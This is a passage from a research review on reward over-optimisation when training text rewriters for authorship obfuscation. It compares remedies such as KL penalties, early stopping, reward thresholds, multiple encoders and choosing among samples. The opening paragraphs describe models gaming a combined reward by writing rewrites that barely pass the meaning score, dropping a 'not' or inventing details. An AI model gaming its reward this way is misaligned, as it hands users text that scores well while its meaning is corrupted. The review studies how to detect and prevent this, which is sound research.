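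The meaning reward is supposed to exclude useless ways of increasing the distance from the author's style. In practice, optimising the combined reward pushes the model towards rewrites that barely score as acceptable on meaning, where losing a "not" or inventing a detail lowers the score only slightly. If the distance reward is large enough, it can outweigh the penalty for falling below that level, as it did with TAROT's very short texts. Aiming for a chosen author's style, as AuthorMix does, leaves the model fewer ways to raise the reward, provided it can't reach the target just by borrowing that author's vocabulary.

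### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | Prevents | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Text that the starting model would hardly ever write | Small edits that reverse the meaning |
| Early stopping | Damage late in training | Damage from the first steps |
| Threshold that cancels the whole reward | Paying for privacy with lost meaning | Errors in texts that pass |
| Length and repetition rules | Empty, padded or looping text | Wrong text of the right length |
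| Several encoders | Tricks that fool only one of them | Errors they share |
| Choosing among samples | Changes to the model itself | Faults present in every sample |

The evidence for **KL penalties** is weaker than their popularity suggests. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty worked like early stopping. It halted the model sooner but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their settings. In preliminary tests, Xu and colleagues found that a stronger penalty didn't stop the model from gaming the reward and kept it from learning the private style. In the story-writing study, the two largest penalties barely improved reward and often made training worse midway, while a very weak one did slightly better than none. A penalty limits how far a model moves, but a small, targeted change can still do a lot of harm within that limit.

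**Early stopping** needs a measure outside the reward to show when to stop. For obfuscation, that could be an entailment score and an attacker, neither of which the reward uses, checked every few dozen steps.

A threshold protects meaning only if failing it cancels the whole reward, as in DP-RFT but not in STAMP. A strict threshold can stall training, because when every sample in a group fails, there is no difference in reward to learn from.

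Keep It Private and ASTRAPOP both relied on length rules, but these help less when length isn't the main problem. Adding a length reward didn't improve the Tibetan translations, and it lowered the score on the Chinese reading test by about two points. A length correction in the 2024 study of DPO didn't fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

A program can score a rewrite with several encoders and use the lowest score as the reward. If two encoders give 0.95 and 0.70, the reward is 0.70, so a trick has to work on both encoders. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models reduced over-optimisation. But sentence encoders learn from similar data and share weaknesses, such as handling negation and swapped roles poorly, so an entailment model is probably a better second scorer than another encoder.

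**Choosing among samples** leaves the language model unchanged. Kandula, Karakos and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Authorship Privacy*, built the Obfuscation Strategy Optimizer, which chooses among four rewriting systems: a translation-style model, a style-transfer model, Llama-2 7B, and Llama-2 applied twice. For each author, it picks the system with the highest average of

log(LUAR distance) + log(SBERT similarity) + log(acceptability) − log(perplexity)

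Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a fixed language model, so the last term favors ordinary phrasing. On texts by 114 authors, the verifier's equal error rate (its error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common) was 3.4% for the originals, 18.6% for rewrites by the best single system and 20.6% for rewrites by the optimizer. Both sets of rewrites had an SBERT similarity of 0.77.

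The gain is small but takes little compute. Four candidates leave little room to exploit the scores, since picking the best of four samples from one model gives a KL divergence of at most 0.64. The blog results show why that restraint helps. Applying Llama-2 a second time raised the LUAR distance from 0.37 to 0.43, but a separate attribution program lost only 0.33 in accuracy, compared with 0.49 after one rewrite and 0.51 with the optimizer. Kandula and colleagues reuse some of the selection scores in their evaluation, used no human readers, and warn that their scores can't guarantee that the facts survive.

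### The curve still missing for rewriting

None of these embedding-reward studies plots human ratings of quality against the reward during training. Gao's curves use a reward model's scores instead of human ratings, and Krishnan and Evans tracked their run without ratings. Bao and Carpuat, like Thillainathan and colleagues, had people rate only the final models' rewrites, so their ratings don't show whether an earlier version would have been better.

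The experiment would be feasible. A team could save ten versions of a rewriter during training, have each rewrite the same 100 comments, and ask three people to rate every rewrite for meaning and readability without knowing which version produced it. That would require 3,000 judgements, about two and a half times as many as Bao and Carpuat collected.
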